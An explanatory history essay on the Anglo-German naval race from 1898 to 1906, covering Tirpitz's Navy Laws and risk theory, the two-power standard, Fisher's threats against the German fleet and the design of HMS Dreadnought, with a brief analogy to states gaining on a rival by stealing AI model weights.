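# The Anglo-German Naval Race as a Case of a Challenger Closing a Technology Gap

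## Britain's naval lead before 1898, and why a narrower gap might mean war

The Anglo-German naval race was a contest in warship building between Britain and the German Empire. It began in 1898, when the German parliament voted money for a battle fleet, and continued in some form until the two countries went to war in August 1914. At the start, Britain had the largest navy in the world. Germany had one of the strongest armies, but its navy could do little more than defend the coast. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so much more powerful than earlier ones that both sides had to restart their count of ships. By 1914 the German navy ranked second in the world. Historians still disagree about how far Germany caught up and whether its catching up helped cause the war.

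### A weapon vital to one side

Britain at the end of the nineteenth century could not feed itself. Broadberry and Vonyó (2025), in *Blockading Britain and Germany during World War 1*, estimate that shortly before the war British farms supplied 35 per cent of the country's calories, while German farms supplied 80 per cent of Germany's. Germany could import most of the rest overland. Much of the difference came from policy. Britain had opened its market to foreign grain in the 1840s and kept it open when cheap American wheat arrived. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, put a tariff on grain in 1879, and German cereal tariffs were around 40 per cent in the last years before the war. German harvests grew while British cereal farming shrank or stood still.

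Britain's dependence on imports was most extreme for bread. In April 1897 Henry Seton-Karr, a member of Parliament, told the House of Commons that five in six people in the kingdom lived on imported breadstuffs, and that on 1 January the country had held less than three weeks' supply. Hansard, the record of debates in Parliament, shows that he was arguing for state granaries and more wheat-growing at home, so he had reason to choose a month when stocks were low. But even the normal supply of wheat and flour was only about seven weeks, according to The Spectator's account of a Royal Commission that reported in 1905. Sir Charles Dilke, who spoke against Seton-Karr, thought starvation unlikely because neutral countries would want to go on selling, and an enemy who had won control of the sea would sooner invade than wait for hunger to work. Either starvation or invasion would have required the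 British fleet to lose first.

The empire added to this dependence. Dilke reminded the House that the navy had to guard the routes to the Cape, on to India, and from India to China. Lord Charles Beresford, a naval officer and member of Parliament, had made a similar case in 1889. According to Hansard, he described the naval budget as the nation's rate of insurance on £680 million of yearly trade and 9.1 million tons of merchant shipping. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Analyzing Germany's Downfall* (2018) describes how the navy spent about a quarter of a century teaching the public that Britain depended on the sea. The navy had an interest in spreading this message because it wanted ships, but the food figures support the claim.

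Germany's danger lay on land. France stood on its western border and Russia on its eastern one, the two had been allies since 1894, and planners in Berlin had to reckon with fighting both at once. For a country in that position the army was the more vital service, as 1914-1918-online's *Pre-war Military Planning* observes. Spending followed the same logic. Another article in that historical encyclopedia, 1914-1918-online, compares the powers in 1904, partly from estimates:

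| 1904 | Britain | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the navy | £36.8 million | £10.7 million |
| Spending on the army | £29.2 million | £36.6 million |
| Soldiers | 209,460 | 606,866 |
| Battleships, finished and under construction | 39 | 24 |

In February 1912 Winston Churchill, the new First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), said in Glasgow that the British fleet was a necessity and the German one "more in the nature of a luxury". The text at the Churchill Archives Centre continues: "It is existence to us; it is expansion to them." Churchill was justifying a larger British margin, and even sympathetic listeners thought he had gone too far. *The Times* called "luxury" an unwise word because the Germans also had seaborne commerce to protect, according to a cable in Papers Past's *Naval Supremacy*. German industry did need oil, rubber and metal ores from overseas,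 and the elder Moltke, the general behind Prussia's victories of the 1860s and 1870s, had come to doubt that Germany could win a long war.

So defeat at sea would have hurt Germany too. It would have hurt slowly, though, and it would not have let a foreign army into Berlin. (The war itself upset everyone's forecasts. Britain fed its people adequately and Germans went hungry, and Broadberry and Vonyó blame the blockade for at most about a quarter of the fall in German food consumption. Governments before 1914 had only the forecasts to go on.)

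### Capital ships and the two-power standard

Navies compared themselves by their capital ships, the largest fighting ships. In the 1890s these were battleships. The term later also covered battlecruisers, which had a battleship's guns but were faster. A typical battleship of around 1900 displaced about 12,000 tons, steamed at 18 knots, and carried four heavy guns, usually of 12-inch bore, along with many lighter ones. Historians call this type the pre-dreadnought.

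In December 1893 Lord George Hamilton, a former First Lord of the Admiralty, gave the Commons the standard reason for counting only the biggest ships: "it is by big ships alone the command of the sea is decided" (Hansard prints the speech in full). Command of the sea meant the ability to use the sea routes and to deny them to an enemy. Cruisers could patrol those routes, but a battleship could destroy any cruiser it caught, so the patrols were safe only if their own side's battle fleet had sunk the enemy's battleships or was keeping them in harbour.

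Seton-Karr disputed this in 1897, arguing that one or two fast raiders loose in the Atlantic would drive up insurance rates and the price of bread however strong the British fleet was. His seconder added that French and German writers were recommending a fleet of modern *Alabamas*, a reference to the Confederate raider of the American Civil War. Counts of capital ships leave out this danger almost entirely, but both governments used them to measure naval strength, and each was frightened by the other's count.

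Under the two-power standard, Britain needed at least as many capital ships as the next two largest navies combined. Ministers tied the standard to a building programme with the Naval Defence Act of 1889, which Hamilton introduced as First Lord. The official estimate in Hansard was £21.5 million for 70 vessels. *The English Navy*, a press cable of the time in Papers Past, lists ten battleships, 42 cruisers and 18 torpedo gunboats. Nearly half the money was to come from a special account with seven yearly instalments, which committed Parliament well beyond the next budget. A year later, in Hansard's *British and Foreign Navies*, Hamilton said the target was for the fleet to equal any two foreign navies combined in fighting power by 1894.

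The two navies he had in mind were those of France and Russia. Germany hardly figured.

The two-power standard was a contested working convention. When Beresford quoted a junior minister as having said that the fleet could fight any two powers, the minister replied that he had said it "ought to be able" to. Admiral Sir Vesey Hamilton, in *Naval Administration* (1896), called the rule "tacitly accepted" and declined to discuss whether it was sufficient. He also cited a fellow admiral's evidence that no very definite rule was possible, because so much depended on who the enemy was and how the war went. Beresford thought £21 million was not half enough, while William Cremer, who opposed the 1889 programme, said he would vote for defence once someone had proved a danger. Another critic complained, in Hansard's *Naval Defence Bill (No. 186)*, that the government had never explained its change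 of mind.

Under the rule, if France and Russia each laid down one battleship, Britain had to lay down two. In 1893 Hamilton, now in opposition, warned that the lead of 1889 was already slipping. By his count, France and Russia would soon have 17 battleships under construction or about to be started, and Britain would have three. Hamilton was attacking the government, and the Chancellor of the Exchequer shook his head at these figures, but the arithmetic of the rule was not in dispute.

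Building against France and Russia also left Britain exposed to a newcomer. On the encyclopedia's count for 1904, France had 17 battleships and Russia 22, which together equalled Britain's 39. But Germany had 24, so the two largest rival navies were now Germany's and Russia's, with 46 between them. Naval strength was still linked to food supply as late as April 1911, when the Admiralty stood by its assurance that war with any two great maritime powers would not materially reduce supplies of wheat and flour (Hansard, 1911).

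### Parity, preponderance and war

A British lead this large is called preponderance, meaning that one rival is clearly superior. Under parity, the rivals are roughly equal in power. Scholars have long disagreed about which is more dangerous, and the two sides give opposite advice to a country whose lead is shrinking.

One view holds that parity invites war because both sides can believe they would win. Suppose two states quarrel over something worth 100 to each, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever won. If each puts its own chance of victory at 60 per cent, each expects 55 from war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. Now suppose one state is far stronger. It puts its chance at 90 per cent, while the weaker state, still a little hopeful, puts its own at 15. They expect 85 and 10, which add up to 95, so there is a settlement both prefer to war, and the weaker side gives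 way, perhaps resentfully. On this view, a narrowing gap is dangerous because it makes the outcome of a war harder to foresee.

The rival view holds that preponderance invites war, because nothing checks the strong. A state that knows it will win can raise its demands, and each concession may leave the victim less able to refuse the next. Eventually the weaker state fights out of desperation, or the stronger one attacks because attacking is cheap. Equality restrains both, since each can make the other pay. Believers in this account would expect a narrowing gap to calm things down, at least once the challenger has become strong enough to be worth avoiding. (Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran German naval building, hoped to get that effect well short of equality, by what he called risk theory.)

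A clear hierarchy is safer if wars usually start because governments misjudge who would win, but a balance is safer if they usually start because strong governments take what they can. Most British politicians held the first view, at least about their own country. Seton-Karr's seconder quoted Lord Dufferin, a senior diplomat, as saying that the stronger a country was, the less danger there was of war. Any European government could have used the same argument to justify ordering more ships. Churchill made a better argument in a 1912 speech, that British preponderance was harmless because a navy, however supreme, could not menace "a single Continental hamlet". That was true, but a superior fleet could still seize colonies, capture merchant ships and close ports.

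Both views describe how power is divided at a given time, but in a race that division changes. The gap can narrow for years without coming near parity, and the leader may begin to expect that it will lose its advantage. It then has a motive for preventive war, which a state starts now because it expects to be weaker later. The challenger, meanwhile, has a motive to avoid war until it is ready. The years of catching up may therefore be dangerous even if the old inequality was peaceful and the eventual equality would be too.

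The balance of naval power also depends on which countries are counted. In 1904 the two continental alliances were close to parity at sea, with 39 battleships for France and Russia against 34 for Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy, and according to the encyclopedia neither side feared an attack. Britain was neutral, and counting its fleet with either alliance would end that parity.

Theories that link a narrowing gap to war are usually about total national power, which includes population, industry, money, armed forces and allies. A lead in one technology is only part of that, and Germany could gain on Britain in battleships without gaining on it in wealth, or the reverse. In 1904 Britain still outspent Germany on army and navy combined, by about £66 million to £47 million. Yet one technology can matter more than its share of the total if a country's survival depends on it. Had Germany matched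 the British fleet, it would have had an equal navy and an army nearly three times as large. This is why a modest change in the number of ships could alarm London so much, and why Germans could sincerely find the alarm excessive.

### Know-how and ships afloat

Even within naval technology, "the gap" can mean either the difference between what two rivals know how to build (the design gap) or the difference between what they have in service (the fleet gap). These two gaps can change at very different speeds.

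Around 1900 the gap in technical knowledge was small. The newest German, French and Russian battleships were nearly the same in size, speed and armour, and all three navies had been following Britain's lead. The gap in fleets was large because Britain had been building for longer and in greater numbers. A country that knew how to build a battleship still needed a slipway, armour plate, heavy guns, trained crews, a parliament willing to pay, and time. In 1893 Hamilton doubted that Britain, the fastest builder, could turn out any considerable number of big ships in under three years. He pointed out that an army could train recruits in months, whereas money spent on a ship gave no return until the ship was finished and armed.

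Because of this delay, ships under construction show how a fleet gap is likely to change. Hamilton credited Britain with 46 available battleships, some of them nearly thirty years old, but still worried about the ships France and Russia were building. Britain looked safe only if ships under construction were left out of the count. A new design can make counts of both existing and unfinished ships misleading, since it may strip the leader's older ships of most of their value. How quickly the leader regains its advantage then depends on who can build the new type in numbers.

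A similar question now arises about artificial intelligence. An AI model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with the weights file and suitable computers can run the model. Developing a leading model takes great quantities of specialised chips, electricity and skilled work, but the file is easy to copy, so a rival state that stole it or obtained it after an accidental release would have the finished model without developing it. People concerned with AI and security ask whether that would make conflict between the two states more or less likely. The naval race is one of the better-documented cases of a challenger trying to close a gap in a technology that its rival thought vital. Its usefulness as a guide depends partly on how much of a lead in AI comes from the weights and how much from the chips, the power supply and the people who developed the model.

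## 1898–1905: The German plan to narrow the gap

Alfred von Tirpitz became head of Germany's Imperial Naval Office in June 1897. At about that time, Britain had 29 first-class battleships and Germany had four. Tirpitz told the Reichstag, the German parliament, that even with older ships included, the navy could mobilise only seven efficient battleships, half as many as it had once had. He asked the deputies to pass a law instead of requesting money one year at a time. His predecessor, Admiral Friedrich von Hollmann, had made yearly requests, and the deputies had cut them until he resigned.

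### A fleet fixed by law

The Navy Law of April 1898 set the fleet at 19 battleships: a flagship, two squadrons of eight, and two in reserve. Twelve already existed or were under construction, and the navy was to get the other seven by the end of the 1903 financial year. The law also required the Reichstag to pay for a replacement for each battleship after 25 years, each large cruiser after 20, and each small cruiser after 15.

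Deputies still voted on the naval budget every year, but they could not refuse the ships without breaking their own law. Opponents said the Reichstag was giving up its power over spending, its one real hold over the emperor's government. Tirpitz replied that shipyards and the makers of armour and guns would not invest in plant that had no other use unless they could count on steady orders. This was a serious point because Germany's warship industry was young.

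The Reichstag did get a ceiling on costs. It did not have to approve more than 408.9 million marks for ships and other one-off expenses over six years. That was about £20 million, slightly less than the estimate for Britain's Naval Defence Act of 1889. If naval spending exceeded the empire's revenue, the government could not cover the difference by raising indirect taxes on mass-consumption goods.

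Early in 1899 Tirpitz assured the Reichstag's budget committee that nobody intended a new naval plan, but the government announced one before the end of the year. By then Britain had gone to war with the Boer republics in South Africa, and German opinion sided with the Boers. In January 1900 British cruisers stopped German mail steamers off the African coast on suspicion of carrying war supplies. Britain apologised, but Tirpitz now had an opportunity to expand the fleet, and the Navy Law of June 1900 doubled the number of battleships.

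| | Law of 1898 | Law of 1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Battleships | 19 | 38 |
| Armoured coast-defence ships | 8 | no separate entry |
| Large cruisers | 12 | 14 |
| Small cruisers | 30 | 38 |
| Lifespan of a battleship | 25 years | 25 years |
| End of the building schedule | 1903 | 1917 |

The eight coast-defence ships were still there. The law of 1900 listed them as battleships, although they displaced only about 3,500 tons each. Since the navy replaced ships by number and not by weight, each of them entitled it to a full-sized battleship when the 25 years were up, and the battleships that Germany designed after 1900 displaced nearly 13,000 tons. Replacement was therefore a way of growing. The schedule provided for 17 replacement battleships between 1901 and 1917, on top of the 11 that would bring the 27 on the list up to 38. (A further law in 1908 cut the lifespan to 20 years and so brought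 the replacements forward.)

### Risk theory

The purpose of the fleet changed between the laws of 1898 and 1900. The Spectator (1913) recounted that the memorandum attached to the first law described a "sortie" fleet, which would wait in harbour for chances to attack parts of a stronger enemy's force. By 1900 Tirpitz's office had dropped that idea because a stronger enemy would sooner or later shut such a fleet in. Germany now needed a fleet that Britain would not want to fight.

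In *The Fleet and Anglo-German Relations*, a letter of February 1896, Tirpitz wrote that a hard-headed Britain would rather have Germany as an enemy than as a strict neutral. Germany would be a rich prize as an enemy, but if it stayed neutral it would profit as Britain's commercial rival. On this view, a wealthy country with a weak navy invited attack.

In February 1900 the budget department of his office drafted a memo, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), on how to remove the temptation. The department ruled out a war of raids on British trade because Germany had too few cruisers and overseas bases ever to catch up. It saw another weakness in Britain's lack of an army able to protect the island if the home fleet lost. The German battle fleet would be a third as strong as the British one under the 1898 law and two-thirds as strong under the new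 law.

The department thought Germany's position would be better still at the outbreak of war. It expected Germany to have two-thirds of its battle-fleet tonnage in service, and Britain only a third. With a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, Germany would then have about a third more tonnage ready to fight on the first day. This is how the drafters could write of German "supremacy" while planning a smaller fleet.

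The memorandum that the government published with the 1900 law rested on a different threat. It allowed that Britain might well win. But a victory over a strong German fleet would cost so many ships that Britain could no longer defend its position in the world against anyone else. This is risk theory. The historian Dirk Bönker, in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), describes the fleet as a lever as well as a deterrent, since Tirpitz expected a Britain that dared not fight to accept Germany as an equal among empires. For that to work, four things had to be true:

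1. Britain could not bring its whole fleet into the North Sea, because it had an empire to guard.
2. Britain could not settle its quarrels with France and Russia, so a weakened British fleet would have enemies ready to take advantage.
3. Britain could not outspend Germany by enough to keep the ratio from falling to 3:2.
4. Britain could not hurt Germany without coming close to the German coast and accepting battle there.

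In 1900 the German plan looked reasonable. The British army was fighting in South Africa, Britain had no ally among the great powers, and two years earlier it had come close to war with France over the upper Nile.

The assumption about France and Russia failed first. Britain settled its colonial disputes with France in April 1904 and with Russia in 1907. By then Russia could have done little to exploit a British defeat anyway, because the Japanese had destroyed its main fleet at Tsushima in May 1905.

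The same changes led Britain to concentrate its battleships closer to home. An alliance with Japan, signed in 1902, made it safer to withdraw battleships from China. Admiral Sir John Fisher became First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, in October 1904, and *The Naval Route to the Abyss* describes how he began moving scattered squadrons closer to Britain with Germany in mind as the main threat. Five battleships from China and four from the Mediterranean helped bring the Channel Fleet up to 17. The redeployment continued until 1912, but after 1904 German planners could not assume that defending the empire would keep the British fleet dispersed.

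The timing makes it doubtful that the German fleet defeated its own purpose by driving Britain into these agreements. In October 1902 Lord Selborne, the First Lord of the Admiralty, told the Cabinet that the new German fleet seemed designed for a possible conflict with Britain's. But according to Bönker's article in the International Encyclopedia of the First World War, fear of France and Russia continued to shape British strategy and building until well after 1906. Other historians think the Admiralty turned its attention to Germany earlier. Either way, Britain had reasons to settle with France that had nothing to do with Tirpitz, and his theory did not account for them.

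The belief that Britain could not outspend Germany was weak from the start. The budget department argued in a memo that Britain's fleet was so large that replacing worn-out ships would take up all its effort, and that it would struggle to find crews. The translated memo puts the replacements Britain needed by 1920 at 11.5 million tons, which must be a slip for about 1.15 million, since the drafters called it nearly three times the whole German fleet. Even the smaller figure is large, but replacement ships are new ships, and in 1904 Britain was spending more than three times as much on its navy as Germany.

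Tirpitz could more plausibly hope that Britain would choose not to spend enough. The two-power standard would not have stopped him. Against 38 German battleships and the 22 that Russia had in 1904, the rule required 60 British ones, which would have put Germany at 63 per cent of British strength. A country that matches each new enemy ship with one of its own keeps the same numerical lead, but its proportional lead shrinks. To keep a 3:2 ratio, Britain had to build three ships for every two German ones, and from 1909 it was willing to build more than that.

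The geographical assumption that lasted longest was that the British would blockade German ports at close range, where Tirpitz's fleet could fight near its own harbours. But Britain could also close the North Sea at its two exits, the Channel and the gap between Scotland and Norway, without coming near the German coast. One German admiral foresaw that "the role of our navy will be a sad one" if Britain did this, as it did in 1914.

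By 1907, when less than half the fleet had been built, two of the four conditions the plan depended on had largely disappeared and a third was doubtful. Tirpitz still kept to the plan. The historian Holger Herwig, as quoted by Weapons and Warfare, says Tirpitz's strategic ideas had hardened into "dogma, inviolable and sacrosanct" by the First World War.

### Two against three

A simple method that the English engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914 can be used to estimate how much damage the German fleet could have done if the plan had worked and Germany had reached 2:3. It appeared too late for Tirpitz to have used it when he chose the ratio.

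Lanchester assumed that every ship can aim at any enemy ship, and that each one knocks out enemies at the same steady rate, k. If B British and G German ships are still fighting, British losses per minute are k × G and German losses are k × B. The larger side therefore loses ships more slowly, and the smaller side's fire weakens further as it shrinks. The equations for these losses are dB/dt = −kG and dG/dt = −kB. It follows that B × dB/dt equals G × dG/dt, so B² − G² stays the same throughout the battle, a result known as Lanchester's square law.

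With 3 against 2, the constant is 9 − 4 = 5. When the last German ship is gone, the British side has √5 ≈ 2.24 left, or about 75 per cent of its original strength. If 57 British battleships fought 38 German ones until every German ship was lost, Britain would lose 15 and have 42 left.

Under the square law, a British fleet that fought Germany at full strength would have lost far fewer ships than common sense suggests. If the two sides had traded ship for ship, Britain would have had 19 left, fewer than Russia alone had in 1904. With the 42 left under the square law, it would still have outnumbered France and Russia, which had 39 between them, and so narrowly met its old standard against those two.

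The result changes a great deal if some of the British ships are elsewhere:

| British battleships in the battle, out of 57 | Survivors of the battle | Total left, with the absent ships |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 42 | 42 |
| 43 | 20 | 34 |
| 38 | 0 | 19 |

With a third of its battleships overseas, Britain would fight on equal terms and both fleets would be wiped out. The German plan therefore depended especially on Britain being unable to concentrate its fleet. If Britain could do so, the losses Tirpitz threatened would shrink to a level that a determined government might accept.

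The budget department also hoped that thorough training would make up for smaller numbers. The square law makes this hope look doubtful too. At odds of 3:2, each German ship would have had to be 2.25 times as effective as a British one, because additional ships both add guns and spread the enemy's fire, so a fleet's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to the quality of its ships.

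Real battles break most of Lanchester's assumptions. Ships in a long line cannot all reach the same targets, smoke and darkness interrupt the firing, and the weaker side usually runs for harbour before it is destroyed. Mines and torpedoes sink ships regardless of how many each side has. The law also treats a ship as either fighting or gone, but many ships would survive a battle needing months of repair. Some of these conditions would have helped Germany in a battle off its own coast, because its crippled ships would have had a port close by while crippled British ships faced a long tow home.

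Tirpitz could also have replied that Germany could deter Britain by threatening losses it would be unwilling to accept, even if they were not ruinous. Fifteen battleships took years to replace, and the British Cabinet could not know in advance whether it would lose 15 ships or 40. But this argument depends on a third navy strong and hostile enough to harm a weakened Britain, and after 1905 there was hardly one.

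### The danger zone

Risk theory applied to a finished fleet. While the fleet was being built, Germany would have enough ships to alarm Britain but too few to survive a British attack. This period, the danger zone, might last most of two decades on the schedule of 1900. In a short commentary, *The Danger Zone in Naval Arms Races*, Holmes (2014) points out that it tempted London to strike while the Royal Navy still had the upper hand, which is the leader's usual motive for preventive war.

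Tirpitz therefore wanted to build quietly, but the emperor, Wilhelm II, did not. In *England and the German Fleet*, part of his memoirs, Tirpitz (1920) complained that, against his wishes, Germany had shown all its ships to King Edward VII at the Kiel regatta in 1904. Edward inspected them and exchanged what Tirpitz thought were meaningful glances with Selborne.

In 1807 Britain attacked Copenhagen, the capital of neutral Denmark, and took the Danish fleet to keep it out of Napoleon's hands. Germans feared that British battleships would appear without warning and do the same to their fleet. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) describes this fear, the "Copenhagen complex", as a regular theme of German popular culture. Senior officers and the emperor shared the fear.

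Fisher gave the Germans reason to fear a British attack on their fleet. In the autumn of 1904, during a crisis with Russia, he reportedly told Edward VII that the navy should go to Kiel, put two British ships beside each German one and take the German ships away, as a policeman takes away a drunk. The king reportedly replied, "My God Fisher, you must be mad." The only account of the conversation is a journalist's, published in 1927, so the wording is doubtful, but Fisher did make the proposal. In December 1904 Selborne wrote about it in dismay to Arthur Balfour, the prime minister, and insisted that Fisher "meant it".

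Newspapers with links to Fisher published similar views. In the *Sunday Sun* that October, Arnold White wrote that Britain had not had such a chance in 50 years to destroy the naval power of Russia and Germany. The *Army and Navy Gazette* remarked in November that Britain had been forced before to wipe out a fleet that might be used against it.

Berlin took Fisher's threat seriously, though he may have made it to keep Germany quiet. On Christmas Eve the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans believed Britain intended to attack, and the next day he wrote privately that the emperor and the responsible military and naval authorities had believed it too. Wilhelm responded by calling in the heads of the army and navy staffs. The only plan they could find was to occupy neutral Denmark at the start of a war and block the straits into the Baltic. Count Schlieffen,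 the army's chief of staff, did not want to spare the troops, but the emperor overruled him.

On 3 February 1905, Arthur Lee, the civil lord of the Admiralty (a junior minister), said in a speech at Eastleigh that in a war the navy would get its blow in first, before the other side had time to read in the papers that war had been declared. The British press hardly noticed. Wilhelm summoned the ambassador and said that his advisers would probably want mines laid in the Elbe and a larger fleet. Balfour thought that the papers had grossly misrepresented Lee and that the Germans were "ludicrously sensitive". Tirpitz was still citing the speech fifteen years later.

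The alarms continued through the year, and by autumn they concerned a British landing as well as the British fleet. In August and September the Channel Fleet cruised in the Baltic and anchored near the German fleet at Swinemünde. In October the Paris newspaper *Le Matin* reported that Britain had promised France to seize the Kiel Canal and land 100,000 men in Schleswig-Holstein if Germany attacked. Historians have found no such promise in the archives. Wilhelm told a visiting financier that the landing would be easy and that the British fleet had been scouting the Danish coast for it. The German general staff based its 1905 war game on the scenario, and the army doubled railway lines leading north.

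### How near Britain came

Britain did not come very close to a surprise attack on Kiel. The Admiralty's records contain no study of one, even a brief one. They do contain plans for war with Germany, including one for a landing in Schleswig-Holstein, but navies plan for many wars, and the landing plan assumed that fighting had already begun. The ministers who would have had to approve an attack were appalled or amused by the idea. In April 1905, when Germany was challenging France over Morocco, Fisher wrote to Lord Lansdowne, the foreign secretary, that Britain could have the German fleet, the canal and Schleswig-Holstein "within a fortnight". Lansdowne joked to Balfour about presenting this to their colleagues as already done, but added that they could not go so fast.

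Fisher was probably bluffing. He told the Kiel story to a journalist he barely knew, and a secretive man would be unlikely to share a real plan that way. When he arranged the Baltic cruise, he wrote to the naval historian Julian Corbett that he had made sure one of his sayings, that the navy's drill ground should be its battleground, was whispered in the emperor's ear. The best evidence that Fisher was serious is the letter from Selborne, who worked with him every day. But even if Fisher was serious, he could not order an attack alone.

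In his memoirs, Tirpitz wrote that Britain was strongly inclined to strike in 1904 and 1905, and that a war would have carried no risk for Britain. He also claimed that the growing German fleet kept the peace. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if Britain could have destroyed the German navy without risk in 1905 and did not, something other than that navy was holding it back.

Several things probably kept Britain from attacking the German fleet while it was still weak. Britain had a comfortable lead and could outbuild Germany, so it had little need to sink German ships. Until Tsushima, the Admiralty worried more about war with Russia and perhaps France. Selborne feared that Germany might join such a war partway through, which was a reason to warn Germany off but a poor reason to start a second war. Sinking the fleet would also have left the German army untouched, with France within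 its reach. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior official at the German foreign ministry, joked that "the English ships have no wheels". Balfour's government was also close to collapse over domestic quarrels, so he was unlikely to attack a country at peace with Britain because of what its fleet might be in 1917.

Fisher's threats and the plain weakness of the German fleet still helped to deter Germany for the moment. When the powers met at Algeciras in early 1906 to settle the Morocco dispute, Wilhelm ordered his diplomats to accept most of what France wanted, on the grounds that neither the artillery nor the navy was ready to fight. But the threats and the fleet's weakness also made a very strong case for more German ships. The Navy League, a mass organisation that campaigned for a larger fleet, demanded a big increase, and Wilhelm wanted the Reichstag to shorten the lifespan of battleships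 at once.

Tirpitz resisted and offered to resign over it. He later explained that a larger demand at that moment would probably have brought a direct threat of war without producing any ships in time to meet it, and that the navy could not have absorbed the extra ships. He had good reason to present himself as the moderate, but the 1906 bill was modest in numbers. It added the six large cruisers that the Reichstag had struck out in 1900. The expensive part was building much bigger battleships and widening the Kiel Canal to take them, which Germany planned because Britain had just introduced a new type of battleship.

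## 1904–1906: HMS Dreadnought and the restart of the count

The new type took its name from HMS *Dreadnought*. Fisher ordered design studies soon after he became First Sea Lord in October 1904. A Committee on Designs, which he appointed and chaired, settled the main features by March 1905. Portsmouth dockyard laid the ship down on 2 October 1905 and launched it in February 1906, and the navy commissioned it on 2 December 1906. A large warship normally took about two years to build. The 1914-1918-online article on battleship design explains that the dockyard saved time by using guns and turrets already completed for other ships. The dockyard also saved time by building the hull from a small range of standard plates.

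### What changed in the ship

Most of the figures below come from the survey of the arms race in 1914-1918-online.

| | Typical new battleship, 1904 | *Dreadnought* |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | about 12,000 tons | nearly 18,000 tons |
| Heavy guns | four, usually 12-inch | ten 12-inch |
| Lighter guns | many, of several sizes | 27 three-inch guns, for use against torpedo boats |
| Engines | piston engines | steam turbines |
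| Top speed | 18 knots | 21 knots |

*Dreadnought* carried its ten heavy guns in five turrets. Two of the turrets, one on each side of the ship, could not fire across the deck, so eight guns could fire at an enemy on either side, compared with four on an older battleship.

Navies had limited battleships to four heavy guns because those guns fired slowly. In 1895 a 12-inch gun might fire once every four minutes, so a battleship's four guns fired about one shell a minute. Medium guns fired much faster, and at short range they did most of the damage. When Japan beat China at the Yalu River in 1894, most of the fighting took place at about 2,200 yards. By 1902, better mountings allowed a 12-inch gun to fire twice a minute. At that rate, *Dreadnought* could fire sixteen 850-pound shells a minute to one side.

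Battles were also likely to take place at longer range. Torpedoes could travel further every few years, which made it dangerous to come close. In August 1904 Russian and Japanese battleships hit each other at around 14,000 yards in the Yellow Sea, although neither side had a rangefinder that worked at even half that distance. Captain William Pakenham, a British observer with the Japanese fleet, reported that 12-inch fire made an impression and that 10-inch shells passed almost unnoticed. (At Tsushima, in May 1905, the fleets fought at 5,000 to 10,000 yards. The committee had already reported by then, so the battle could only confirm its choice.)

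To hit a ship several miles away, a crew has to estimate the distance and raise the gun barrel to suit, then adjust it as an observer high on the mast watches where the shells fall and calls out corrections. Navies call the instruments and methods for doing this fire control. Guns of different calibres complicate it because lighter shells lose speed sooner. A 12-inch and a 9.2-inch gun therefore need different settings for the same target, with separate calculations and corrections. *Dreadnought* had ten identical guns, so one set of figures served the whole ship, and Fisher's committee itself gave this reason for choosing them. The ship was also among the first in the British navy with electrical instruments for sending the range to the turrets.

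Many accounts add that observers could not tell the splash of a 12-inch shell from that of a smaller one. Some historians doubt that this influenced the design. The designers do not seem to have discussed it, and gunners in 1905 had not yet developed the method of correcting their aim by whole salvoes, for which the confusion would have mattered most.

The engines were the riskier novelty. In a piston engine, steam pushes heavy pistons back and forth, and cranks convert this movement into rotation. In a turbine, steam rushes through rings of blades and turns the shaft directly. Charles Parsons had invented the forerunner of the marine turbine in 1884 and demonstrated a turbine yacht at 34 knots in 1897, but when the committee met in 1905, no navy had put turbines in a large warship. Turbines saved about 1,100 tons. *Dreadnought* reached 21.6 knots on trial, about three knots faster than older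 battleships. The captain of a faster ship can close in or stay away, and so keep the fight at the range that suits his guns.

The committee also produced the first battlecruisers, the three ships of the *Invincible* class. They had eight 12-inch guns and much thinner armour than *Dreadnought*, and could exceed 25 knots. The navy's budget for 1905–6 provided for one battleship and four battlecruisers, but the government later dropped one of the four. Historians who debate Fisher's intentions emphasise the proportion of battlecruisers to battleships.

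### An idea already abroad

Several people had proposed a battleship with only heavy guns before Fisher had one built. In 1903 the Italian designer Vittorio Cuniberti, whose own navy had not taken up the idea, published a plan for an ideal British battleship in the yearbook *Jane's Fighting Ships*. The ship was to carry twelve 12-inch guns, displace 17,000 tons and reach 24 knots. In the same year Homer Poundstone, an American naval officer, argued in print for twelve 11-inch guns. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, thinks it inconceivable that a gunnery enthusiast like Fisher missed either article. One of the Admiralty's designers had also drawn a version of the *Lord Nelson*, the class before *Dreadnought*, with twelve 12-inch guns, but the Admiralty turned it down.

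Japan laid down the battleship *Satsuma* in May 1905, five months before *Dreadnought*, and planned to give it twelve 12-inch guns. But Japan was at war, short of money, and had to import such guns from Britain, so it finished the ship with four of them and put 10-inch guns in the remaining places. Herwig says in *New Course* that Japan's decision to build naturally affected Fisher's. The United States authorised two ships with eight 12-inch guns each in March 1905, but did not lay them down until December 1906, when *Dreadnought* was already in service, or complete them until early 1910.

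The naval history site Navy General Board still calls *Dreadnought*'s combination of speed and new technology unique, and no other navy came close to matching its building time. But the design gap between Britain and its rivals was narrow, and a foreign navy that wanted such a ship could read about the idea in *Jane's*.

### Did Britain throw away its lead?

Britain had the most older battleships, so it had the most to lose if *Dreadnought* made them obsolete. Sondhaus, in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910*, states without qualification that the ship eliminated Britain's existing advantage and gave Germany an opening.

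Fisher already had critics, some of them very well qualified. Rear-Admiral Sir Reginald Custance, a former director of naval intelligence, attacked his policies in *Blackwood's Magazine* under the pen-name "Barfleur". Lord Brassey's *Naval Annual* for 1905 pointed out that three medium-sized battleships cost the same as two large ones and together carried more guns, and it warned against risking so much in a single ship. Sir William White, who had designed the battleships of the 1889 programme, objected in April 1906 to the secrecy around the new ships. He wrote that foreign professionals could see what mattered anyway and that only the British public was uninformed. He also thought the official price of £1.68 million, against about £1.5 million for a *Lord Nelson*, was far too low, because the Admiralty must have ordered many of the parts under earlier budgets.

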